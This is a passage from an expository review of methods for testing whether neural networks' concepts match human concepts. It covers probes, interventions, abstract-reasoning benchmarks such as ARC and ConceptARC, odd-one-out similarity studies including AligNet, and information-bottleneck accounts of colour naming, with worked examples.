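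The choice of examples makes a large difference. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared two explanations of a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, one made with the labelled images in ADE20k and the other with those in Pascal. With ADE20k, the main concepts behind "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. Only the Pascal explanation rated "dog" as important for recognising corn fields. The paper also used each collection to name the same 123 units in the network, and 60 of them received very different names. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

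Concept activation vectors, the directions that researchers fit to examples of a concept, also varied with the image collection used. For 32 concepts that the network's representations predicted reasonably well, the directions fitted on ADE20k and Pascal images were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. This may overstate the disagreement, because very different directions can separate the same two groups of points in a space with many dimensions. But it means that a good probe score doesn't identify a unique direction. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the collections' content caused the mismatch, since dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. They recommend using examples that resemble the network's own training data.

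They also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they supposedly explained. One explanation of "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". A network that recognises bathrooms more easily than bathtubs probably doesn't rely on detecting bathtubs to recognise bathrooms.

### Changing the concept and watching the behaviour

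A probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe detects, so researchers also remove or add the feature and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the concept.

Suppose the network in the example also tags photographs as "pet", with a score equal to twice the second unit. The tag depends on leashes alone. A photograph of a dog on a leash scores 6. Removing the "dog" feature from its representation gives

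$$(4, 3) - 5 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (0, 0),$$

and the score drops to 0. Adding the same amount of the feature to the empty street raises its score from 0 to 6. Both results are what one would expect if the network tagged pets by recognising dogs, yet both effects came entirely through the leash unit. Setting only the first unit to zero would have exposed this, because the score would have stayed at 6. An intervention is good evidence that a direction matters. It is much weaker evidence about the name of the direction, unless researchers also change the concept separately from the things that usually accompany it.

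Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the literature has a more basic problem, which is that researchers rarely say what it would take for a network to represent a human concept, so they offer suggestive pictures instead of falsifiable claims. His own definition resembles the standard that Barez and colleagues set for a feature. To represent a concept, a part of the network must become active on instances of it, and removing or altering that part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions.

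Freiesleben applies this to network dissection, a method that compares where a unit is active in an image with where people have marked a concept. An overlap of just 4% of the combined area was enough to count as a match, and even the best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, 37 separate units were matched to "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the affected classes by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes the small effects as evidence that these units don't represent the concepts they were named after. The effects could also mean that the network spreads a concept over many units, so that it survives the loss of a few. His definition allows for this, since a "part" can be a combination of units.

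The definition makes the claim testable, but it is too lenient. The leash-contaminated feature is active on every dog, and removing it changes the predictions, so it meets both conditions. As Freiesleben words it, the first condition covers only instances of the concept and does not specify how the feature should respond to a leash.

Concept leakage can make a concept in a concept bottleneck model differ from the human one, even though people supply the labels. Suppose such a model gives "dog" a value of 0.95 for leashed dogs and 0.80 for loose ones, and uses its concept values to classify photographs as city or farm. Both values indicate a dog, but the second half of the model can learn to treat anything above 0.9 as a sign of a city. If the model misses a dog on a farm and a user corrects the value to 1, the correction will push the answer towards "city". One check is to round every concept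 value to 0 or 1 and measure how much accuracy falls. A fall shows that the decimals held information that the rounded values lack, though some of it may be legitimate uncertainty about whether the photograph contains a dog.

### Covering the same cases

To test whether a "dog" feature matches the human concept, testers can use cases that separate dogs from things that resemble them or often appear with them, such as hairless dogs, foxes, toy dogs, and dogs in unfamiliar places. A feature that passes other tests may still fail by responding to a leash on a hook. Passing rules out only the alternatives that the testers thought of.

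Some alternatives to the human concept are hard to think of. Freiesleben recounts a well-known experiment in which noise too faint for people to notice made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues later proposed that networks partly rely on subtle patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs but that people don't use, an explanation Freiesleben finds persuasive. Two concepts can therefore agree on every ordinary photograph of a panda and disagree on a slightly altered one.

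Standard tests miss differences between a network's concept and the human one because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell (2022) argue that understanding a concept means being able to use it in varied contexts, and that tests should vary the context on purpose. They worked with RAVEN, a set of computer-generated puzzles in the style of an IQ test, in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid of shapes. RAVEN was already known to allow shortcuts, since networks shown only the answer choices had scored over 90% on the original version.

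Odouard and Mitchell trained two successful networks on RAVEN, then wrote 210 new puzzles about sameness and 80 about progression.

| Network | RAVEN test puzzles | New sameness puzzles | New progression puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

Both networks solved a puzzle in which colour stayed the same along each row, but failed one in which each small shape matched the larger shape around it. A person would see both as examples of sameness. Odouard and Mitchell designed the new puzzles to be easy for people but had not yet tested them on anyone, so the networks' performance may have dropped partly because the new puzzles were harder.

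### Standing in the same relations to other concepts

A network's confusions can show which concepts it treats as similar, just as a person looking at a distant animal may confuse a dog with a wolf but not with a rope. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) compares these confusions with a human-made hierarchy, such as one that groups dogs and wolves under "animal".

The method takes the probabilities a network gives to each class for an image and adds them up through the hierarchy, so that each broader category gets the sum of the classes under it. Suppose a network gives one photograph 0.5 for dog, 0.4 for wolf and 0.1 for rope. The total for "animal" is 0.9. If it gives a second photograph 0.5 for dog, 0.1 for wolf and 0.4 for rope, the total is 0.6. The network's uncertainty about the class is the same for both photographs, but for the first it is mostly between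 two animals.

Boggust and colleagues measure the uncertainty by its entropy, $H = -\sum p \log p$, which is zero when one option has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Their main score, abstraction match, is the average amount of entropy that disappears on moving up a level:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(H_i^{\text{lower}} - H_i^{\text{higher}}\right).$$

Grouping the labels into "animal" and "object" removes 66% of the entropy for the first photograph and 29% for the second. A network that relied on the leash-contaminated feature would probably make many confusions like those for the second photograph, and so fail this test even if its most likely answer was usually right.

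The team tried this on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes that fall into 20 broader groups. The classifier was right only 67.7% of the time, but for photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74% of its uncertainty disappeared when those classes were combined into the group "people". Its uncertainty also fell considerably for the tree group. Most mistakes were less benign, and in half of them the classifier spread its confidence over at least four unrelated concepts.

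A mismatch can also come from a flaw in the hierarchy. The classifier confused sharks with whales and dolphins. The hierarchy separates them because sharks are fish, but gills are not visible in an image 32 pixels wide. The hierarchy also divides vehicles into two groups arbitrarily, because its designers wanted exactly five classes in each group. When Boggust and colleagues showed medical coding experts how a hospital dataset used the World Health Organization's disease categories, the experts found places where the dataset departed from the official guidance and others where the categories themselves were flawed. The method therefore measures agreement with one written version of human concepts. It also uses a network's outputs as a stand-in for its representations.

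### Helping a person predict the system

Someone who learns that the "pet" tag depends on a "dog" feature can use that to predict when the tag will appear. They will wrongly expect no tag on the leash on its hook, but they will usually be right about photographs of dogs on leashes, so the result of this test again depends on the cases. The label "dog or leash" would give better predictions, although it doesn't name a concept people normally use. For practical purposes, this test is the strongest of the five, because people want explanations so that they can predict what a system will do. But an accurate description of a concept people don't use could also pass it.

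Ramaswamy and colleagues ran such a test with 125 people recruited online. Participants who saw explanations made of eight concepts predicted the network's output correctly 64.8% of the time on average, compared with 60.0% for those who saw example images. Individual scores varied so widely that this difference amounts to little or no advantage for the concept explanations.

Part of the difficulty was spotting the concepts. Participants recognised 71.7% of the relevant concepts in an image when there were eight to look for, and 56.8% when there were 32. Most wanted no more than 32, while existing methods use hundreds or thousands. One of the team's own explanations, for a photograph of a bedroom, adds and subtracts 37 concepts. A longer list may describe the network more accurately but be less useful to the reader.

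### Whether models solve abstract puzzles by the intended rule

People outside an AI company usually can't inspect the features of its best models, so they have to judge a model's concepts from how it uses them. Much of this work relies on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Chollet built the puzzles around ideas that people grasp early in life, such as objects, counting and basic spatial relations.

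Early programs did badly on the original ARC puzzles, but by December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 90.5% on them and 54.2% on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Newer models have since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2. An answer counts only if every cell is right, so guesswork can't explain such scores. A near-perfect score means that the model's rules give the intended answers on nearly all the test grids. But each puzzle has only one or a few test grids, and a rule other than the intended one can give the right answers on those.

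Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, checked how often models solve puzzles using rules other than the intended ones. They used ConceptARC, a relatively easy set of puzzles organised around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", and asked three models to state their rule as well as fill in the grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 stated this rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. Gemini's rule fits every demonstration, but it relies on code numbers that are arbitrary.

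OpenAI's o3 filled in about 76% of the grids correctly, slightly more than the 73% people got right. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw pictures while the models read the grids as numbers, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. A model might also state a different rule from the one it used, though in over 90% of the cases checked, the grid did follow from the stated rule. But when o3 worked from pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles and filled in only 29% correctly. Accuracy can therefore underestimate a model's grasp of a concept as well as overestimate it.

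These models are now old, and their successors may well find the intended rule more often. Beger and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-5.2, by replacing the digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves the intended rules unchanged. At medium reasoning effort, its scores on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%, and its score on ARC-AGI-2 fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. Its performance evidently depended partly on the familiar digits.

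Another approach tests the same rule through several tasks. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, had five models write a program for each puzzle's rule, judge whether pairs of grids follow it, make a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The models solved 63–89% of the original ARC puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five tasks on 21–58%. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1–8%.

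A model given five tasks also has five chances to make a mistake. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed, it failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. On these puzzles, at least, most of the failures seem to come from general unreliability, and a smaller part from the change of task. When a model wrote a correct program but got another task wrong, its wrong answer matched its own program only about a fifth of the time, so it usually wasn't just applying a slightly different rule consistently. The team ran the models mostly at low reasoning effort and did not give people the same five tasks, so it is unclear how far short of people the models fell.

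*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of test grids with 1,600 new puzzles that have ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best openly available model in the study, got at least one grid right on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. Some puzzles may have been unreasonably hard, but for 69% of the puzzles at least one model solved each of the ten grids. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the grids for "center" but only 36% for "same and different", the kind of concept the RAVEN networks had also struggled with.

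Because these models are open, Mondorf and colleagues could also compare their internal representations of different puzzles. They compared each puzzle with two others, one that used the same operation, such as recolouring or removing objects, and one that didn't. In one of Qwen's later layers, the puzzle with the same operation was closer 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. When the puzzles shared one of the 16 concepts instead, the figure was only 65%. The advantage for operations hardly changed when the team compared only puzzles that looked alike.

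A person who had to assign each puzzle to one of the 16 concepts chose the intended one 97% of the time. But people who weren't given the concepts might group the puzzles by operation, as the model does. It is also unclear whether the model relies on its grouping to solve the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues suggest testing this by shifting a puzzle's representation towards another group and checking whether the model then applies that group's operation.

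## Comparing human and machine judgments of similarity

Researchers can also compare human and machine concepts by asking people and the machine which things are alike, then checking how often the answers match. This method doesn't require them to locate a concept inside the network first. The answers are evidence about concepts because people seem to rely on similarity when they apply a concept, as they do in Medin and Schaffer's model. For example, someone who finds a penguin more like a robin than like a seal probably has something close to the usual concept of a bird.

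Similarity judgments let researchers compare a network with a person even though nobody knows how to match the hundreds of numbers in the network's representation to anything in the person's head. For example, researchers can test whether each treats a fox as more like a cat or a starfish. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same items as similar and different.

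A similarity judgment doesn't show why someone made it. One person may group a fox with a cat because both are mammals, and another because both have pointed ears. The judgment also doesn't show what either person would infer from the grouping, such as whether foxes feed their young on milk. A machine could therefore match people's judgments closely but fail to draw the inferences that make "mammal" a useful concept.

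### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The choice implies that the other two are the most similar pair. Much of the research relies on THINGS, a collection that includes photographs of 1,854 objects and 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments about them from 12,340 people. These judgments cover less than 0.5% of the roughly one billion possible triplets, so researchers often fit a statistical model to them to estimate the rest.

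To get a network's choice, researchers run the three pictures through it and score the similarity of each pair of representations, usually with a dot product. The picture outside the highest-scoring pair is the network's odd one out.

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of choosing the odd one out from a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as texture and background colour.

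Suppose a representation has just two numbers, one for how mammal-like the object looks and one for a certain texture and background. The fox is at (1, 1), the cat at (1, 0) and the starfish at (0, 1.5). The fox and the starfish then score 1 × 0 + 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, which makes them the most similar pair, so the network picks the cat. The scores can also be turned into probabilities:

$$P(\text{cat is the odd one out}) = \frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5} + e^{1} + e^{0}} \approx 0.55.$$

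Now double the first number in every representation and halve the second.

| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Original score | Probability | Rescaled score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and cat | Starfish | 1.0 | 33% | 4.0 | 96% |
| Fox and starfish | Cat | 1.5 | 55% | 0.4 | 3% |
| Cat and starfish | Fox | 0.0 | 12% | 0.0 | 2% |

After rescaling, the network picks the starfish, as people do. The network already had the information that separates mammals from starfish, but that information had too little weight before rescaling.

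People disagree about some triplets, such as lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle. Their disagreement limits how accurately any model can predict individual people's choices. If two-thirds of people give the most popular answer, a model that always gives that answer will be right only two-thirds of the time. This limit, called the noise ceiling, is about 67% for THINGS, while guessing would score 33%.

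### Early evidence from image models

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.099) between how well image models labelled ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and how often they matched people's similarity judgments on THINGS. Networks with the same design but different training objectives got substantially different THINGS scores, whereas networks with different designs and the same objective got similar ones.

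Model size also had essentially no effect on agreement with human judgments, while the training data had a large effect. Agreement varied by concept too: according to *Human alignment of neural network representations*, the models did well on triplets that depended on food or animals and badly on those that depended on royal or sports-related objects. This makes sense if the models rely on appearance, since a crown and a throne are related by who uses them rather than by how they look.

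A likely reason for the weak relationship is that most training objectives reward fine distinctions. A classifier has to tell a fox from a cat, but its training doesn't directly reward placing both of them further from a starfish than from each other.

### Training image models on human judgments

One remedy is to train a model on the human judgments. However, THINGS has only one photograph per object in this task, and a large model trained directly on so few pictures overfits: it learns their peculiarities and loses some of its earlier skills. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, avoided this problem by first training a "teacher" model to imitate human judgments, then using it to judge far more pictures than people could.

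The teacher was SigLIP, a Google model trained on pictures paired with text. The team left the model itself unchanged and learned only a matrix $W$ and a list of numbers $b$ to transform its representations:

$$x' = Wx + b.$$

This works like the rescaling of the fox, the cat and the starfish, except that $W$ can also mix dimensions. Most triplets in THINGS come with one person's answer, which doesn't reveal how divided people would be. The team therefore used a statistical model of all the judgments to estimate the probability $p_k$ that people would pick each picture $k$. They then chose $W$ and $b$ to reduce the gap between these probabilities and the teacher's own probabilities $q_k$,

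$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero only if the two sets match. A penalty kept $W$ close to a simple rescaling of the whole space, to preserve what SigLIP already represented about closely related things. The teacher's accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, fairly close to the noise ceiling.

Next, the team sorted over a million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's representations. To build a dataset called AligNet, they made ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet. They then trained several "student" models to match those probabilities, penalizing large departures from the models' original weights. The students had originally learned from labels, captions, pictures paired with text, or pictures alone.

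To test the student models, the team collected a new set of judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. Its coarse-grained triplets show three different kinds of thing, its fine-grained triplets show three pictures from one category, and its class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. Before AligNet training, the models matched the majority human answer on 36–57% of the coarse-grained triplets, and the worst barely did better than chance. After training, they matched it on 66–69%. People agreed with one another about 62% of the time.

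| Kind of triplet | Agreement between people | Image classifier, before and after | DINOv2, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 61.9% | 36.1%, 67.7% | 57.4%, 68.6% | 61.3% |
| Fine-grained | 65.9% | 46.0%, 60.0% | 57.7%, 62.2% | 61.3% |
| Class-boundary | 89.2% | 88.7%, 94.0% | 89.7%, 93.5% | 89.9% |

Meta trained DINOv2 on unlabeled pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that handles both text and pictures, received no AligNet training and answered the questions in words. It did better on coarse-grained triplets than the vision models without AligNet training, but worse than the students. The students' gains from AligNet training were smaller on fine-grained triplets, where one student didn't improve at all.

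The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. People took about 3.3 seconds to answer a typical coarse-grained triplet and 2.0 seconds for a class-boundary one, and they tended to be slower where they disagreed more. Training raised the correlation between the students' uncertainty about coarse-grained triplets and people's response times from between −0.01 and 0.18 to 0.48–0.51. Some improvement was expected because the team had trained the teacher on estimates of human uncertainty, but neither the teacher nor the students had any data on response times.

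### How a model can exceed human agreement

A model can agree with people more than people agree with one another because the Levels test compares the model with the majority. Suppose that on every triplet four people choose one picture and the fifth chooses another. Muttenthaler and colleagues measure human agreement by checking each person's answer against the majority of the other four. The four who agree pass and the fifth fails, so human agreement is 80%. A model that always gives the most popular answer scores 100%.

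A score above human agreement means that the model predicts the group's usual answer better than a typical member does, just as an average of many people's guesses can beat most of the individual guesses. Such a score doesn't mean that the model's concepts are more human than a person's, and a person who disagrees with the majority may have a good reason.

### Copied answers or acquired concepts

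There is some evidence that the students acquired the concepts behind human answers and did not only learn to imitate the answers. Straightforward memorisation is unlikely, because the students never saw a human judgment about the ImageNet pictures they trained on. They also improved on tasks with a different format. In one, people arrange pictures on a screen so that similar things are close together. On one set of pictures, the correlation between the image classifier's similarities and people's arrangements rose from 0.06 to 0.75.

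The students generalised better on tasks that don't involve judging similarity, which is a stronger reply to the sceptic. In one-shot learning, a simple classifier learns each category from a single labelled picture. AligNet training improved one-shot accuracy in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset that Muttenthaler and colleagues report. DINOv2's accuracy at recognising pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its original level. The students also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, for example when they learned "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and were tested on poodles. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

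But much of this improvement didn't come from the human judgments. In a control experiment, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained students the same way with the original SigLIP as the teacher, without the transformation learned from people. These students made most of the same gains in one-shot learning, and the human-aligned teacher added a small but consistent improvement. The better generalisation is therefore good evidence that the students learned something useful from a strong teacher, but weaker evidence that they acquired human concepts.

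The control also shows that the human judgments mattered on coarse-grained triplets. The original teacher raised the image classifier's score from 36% to 56%, while the human-aligned teacher raised it to 68%. For DINOv2, the original teacher lowered the score from 57% to 49%, while the human-aligned teacher raised it to 69%.

The team then looked for pairs of pictures from the same category on which the two versions of the image classifier disagreed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures were in content, ignoring superficial features. All 49 gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the human-aligned version treated as more similar. The other version seemed to rely more on features such as colour and style, and might separate a black-and-white photograph of a golf cart from a colour one. The student models had learned from people some ability to discount such differences,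 even in pictures that nobody had judged during training.

In another control, a network trained on AligNet from scratch did almost as well on THINGS as the other students. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. The network could therefore sort pictures roughly as people do without representing many of the distinctions needed to recognise what the pictures show.

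Even when a model makes the correct choice, the basis for its choice may differ from a person's. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, examined this in VGG-16, an older image classifier that was not trained on human judgments. They generated 20 million odd-one-out choices from the network and found a small set of 70 dimensions that could account for them. The same method gave 68 dimensions for the human judgments in THINGS. Raters who didn't know whether a dimension came from the network or from people then classified each one as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "related to food") or a mixture.

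Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network relied much more on visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which was trained on pictures with text. The network and people often made the same choice using different dimensions. For example, the network dimension that best matched the human "animal" dimension had low values for some animals but high values for cages and mesh. Photographs of zoo animals could hide this difference because they contain both the animals and the cages or mesh.

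VGG-16 wasn't fitted to people's choices, so these results don't show that the AligNet students have the same fault, but they do show why accuracy alone can't rule out the sceptic's objection. A better test would be to find the dimensions behind the students' choices, or to vary whether a picture contains an animal separately from its cages and background and see which change alters the choice. On the present evidence, the students learned a broad human-like organisation that carries over to new pictures and tasks. It is still unclear whether that organisation contains the concept of an animal or a visual approximation that works for most photographs.

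### Similarity in language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same kind of question in words. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models which of two objects was more similar to a third. They chose 128 objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, from THINGS and collected 35,000 answers from each model. They used the answers to build a map in which objects judged similar lie close together. They then rotated and rescaled this map to fit one built from human judgments, and measured how well the two matched.

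The best predictor of a good match was instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and suitable responses after it has learned to predict text. Models with wider internal layers and longer context windows (the amount of text they can process at once) also matched people better. Model size correlated with a better match (0.45), but had no separate effect once the researchers accounted for the other differences between models. Training on images as well as text predicted a slightly worse match, though the study included few such models.

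These results are correlations, and companies change many things at once between models. The role of instruction tuning is especially hard to interpret because the researchers built the maps from the models' answers, not their internal representations. A model without instruction tuning may represent the objects in much the same way but be worse at answering the question.

Models with high scores on standard benchmarks did not always judge similarity as people do. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. FastText, an older set of word embeddings far smaller than any of the language models, did surprisingly well.

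In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models' internal representations directly. They gave the models definitions instead of words, because a word such as "bat" can be ambiguous, while a definition such as "Earth's natural satellite" picks out one concept. Each prompt contained examples of definitions paired with words, followed by a new definition, and the model had to produce the right word. With 24 examples, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, gave exactly the intended word 89% of the time. The researchers took the representation the model formed just before answering as its representation of the concept.

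They then used these representations to predict people's choices on THINGS. The predictions were 52% accurate, even though the model had learned only from text and people had judged photographs. FastText's accuracy was 43%. The same representations placed objects in the right broad category 91% of the time and could also predict how people rank things on particular scales, such as animals by speed.

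The model still fell well short of the noise ceiling. It did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture, which image models tended to overuse. Some of what people know about objects may be hard to learn from text, or absent from it. Xu and colleagues compare the gap to findings about people born blind, who learn about colour mostly by inference and whose knowledge of it differs noticeably from that of sighted people.

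How closely a language model seems to match people also depends on what researchers compare. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model judgments of sentences, including sarcasm and slang. The judgments matched fairly well, but the patterns of similarity among the sentences matched substantially less well, even for GPT-4, the most human-like model in the study. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a more favourable result for objects from Du and colleagues, who used odd-one-out judgments to derive 66 dimensions each for people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret and strongly aligned with the human ones.

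### Similarity depends on context

People's judgments of similarity change with what they are attending to. In the bird example, attention to flight put the bat with the robin. The comparisons above all treat the similarity of two things as more or less fixed. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky objected to treating similarity as a distance between points, partly because judgments change in this way and partly because people may find one thing more like a second than the second is like the first. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky showed that distances could still predict people's judgments well if the dimensions were reweighted for each context.

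Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, added a version of this idea to image models. In one example, a model that ignores context is given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, and picks the dog as the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. When people saw the same pictures alongside a deer, they picked the canoe, because the dog and the cart both involve animals.

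The new model uses the context picture $c$ to produce a matrix $A_c$, which changes how much each direction in the representation space counts. The similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$s_{ij|c} = x_i^\top A_c\, x_j.$$

Suppose the two dimensions are "animal" and "vehicle", with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the horse-cart at (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart scores 0.6 with the dog and 0.8 with the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle", the scores become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out.

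Taking context into account improved accuracy by up to 15% over a similar model that did not. The AligNet students also improved, so matching people's average judgments on THINGS had not been enough for them to predict how those judgments shift with context. The researchers tested only one kind of context, a picture shown at the same time, but people's goals and recent experience also affect which similarities they notice.

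A single alignment score therefore describes only how well a model matches people in the contexts the test uses, and it also depends on which people took the test. A model could score well on THINGS by grouping the horse-cart with the canoe, but that grouping would be wrong for someone sorting objects by whether they need feeding.

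## Coarse-graining and the details a concept discards

The AligNet students' concepts came closer to people's partly because the students learned to ignore colour and style in pictures. If engineers could choose which details a machine discards, they might be able to bring its concepts closer to human ones.

### Physical, perceptual and conceptual coarse-graining

A coarse-graining is a rule $f$ that maps each state in a detailed set $X$ to a state in a smaller set $Z$. For example, rounding weights to the nearest kilogram maps both 2.8 kg and 3.1 kg to 3 kg. The detailed states that share a value form a cell, and each state in $X$ belongs to exactly one cell. The value $f(x)$ identifies the cell but not which of its members $x$ was. Describing how people use words requires a probability $p(z \mid x)$ instead of a fixed rule, because the same person may call a shade "blue" one day and "green"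 the next.

Physicists coarse-grain when they describe a gas by its temperature. A litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules, each with its own position and velocity, and a vast number of arrangements share any one temperature. Yet the gas's temperature alone is enough to predict which way heat will flow when it touches something warmer or colder. The usefulness of temperature doesn't seem to depend on who measures it, so people who think the world itself fixes the right abstractions often cite it as an example.

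The senses also coarse-grain, and people have no choice about it. Human eyes have only three kinds of colour receptor, so a mixture of red and green light from a screen can look identical to the pure yellow of a sodium lamp. The two lights are physically different, but the receptors respond to them in the same way, so people cannot see the difference even if they look more carefully.

People can recover the details that a concept discards. Someone who classifies a robin as a bird still sees its red breast and can later use it to tell the robin from a wren. People can also change the grouping to suit the task, such as by grouping robins with bats when choosing netting for an attic.

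Image networks skip much of the coarse-graining that human perception does. They receive the exact value of every pixel, including differences too faint for people to notice, and can base their categories on those differences.

Coarse-graining can't add information. If $I(X;Y)$ is the amount that the detailed state reveals about some other quantity $Y$, then for every rule $f$

$$I(f(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

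Coarse-graining discards details and can't add information. A blurred photograph, for example, contains no more information about the animal in it than the sharp original. Coarse-graining is useful because a shorter description is easier to store and pass on, and because a learner who never sees certain details can't come to rely on them. The first benefit matters most in research on words, and the second in research on vision.

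### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 2000 as a way to weigh what a summary costs against what it is good for. The method looks for the assignment of items to categories that minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

Here $X$ is the item, $Z$ is its category, and $Y$ is whatever the category should help someone predict. Mutual information, written $I$, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. The first term is a penalty for keeping detail, and it grows as the category reveals more about which item it came from. $I(Z;Y)$ is the benefit, and $\beta$ sets how many bits of penalty one bit of benefit offsets.

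Suppose a speaker sees a piece of cloth that is equally likely to be light blue, dark blue, light green or dark green. The speaker names the colour so that a listener can find the cloth under different lighting. Three times out of four, the cloth looks the same to the listener. Otherwise it looks like the other shade of the same hue. $X$ is the shade the speaker sees, $Z$ is the word, and $Y$ is the shade the listener sees.

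If the language has one word for blue and one for green, the word narrows the speaker's four shades to two and the listener's four options to two, so it carries 1 bit about $X$ and 1 bit about $Y$. Words for "light" and "dark" also carry 1 bit about $X$, but only 0.19 bits about $Y$, because they give no information about hue and are wrong about lightness a quarter of the time.

| Vocabulary | Cost $I(X;Z)$ | Benefit $I(Z;Y)$ | Objective, $\beta = 3$ | Objective, $\beta = 8$ |
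|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Blue" and "green" | 1 | 1 | −2.0 | −7.0 |
| "Light" and "dark" | 1 | 0.19 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.19 | −1.6 | −7.5 |

The best vocabulary is the one with the lowest value, which is "blue" and "green" when $\beta$ is 3 and the four words when it is 8. The change comes at about 5.3, where the extra 0.19 bits of benefit, multiplied by $\beta$, equal the extra bit of cost. If $\beta$ is below 1, even naming the hue adds more cost than weighted benefit, so the best vocabulary has a single word. "Light" and "dark" are not the best choice at any value of $\beta$.

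Real languages differ in roughly this way. Many use one word for both blue and green, while Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue. Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the information bottleneck to colour naming in 2018, and later to the names of animals. They found that colour vocabularies of very different sizes come close to the best trade-off available, each for its own value of $\beta$. On this account, speakers of a language with few colour words still categorise colours well, but with less precision.

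So people don't all share one set of colour concepts for a machine to match. A system that groups shades exactly as English speakers do will merge two categories that Russian speakers keep apart. The result also depends on having a suitable $Y$. Researchers can build one for colour from measurements of how similar shades look to people, but it is much less obvious what a category such as "furniture" should help someone predict.

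### Compression in language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) adapted the bottleneck to compare people with more than 40 language models. They digitised three studies from the 1970s, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, in which people had rated how well items fit a category. Together the studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

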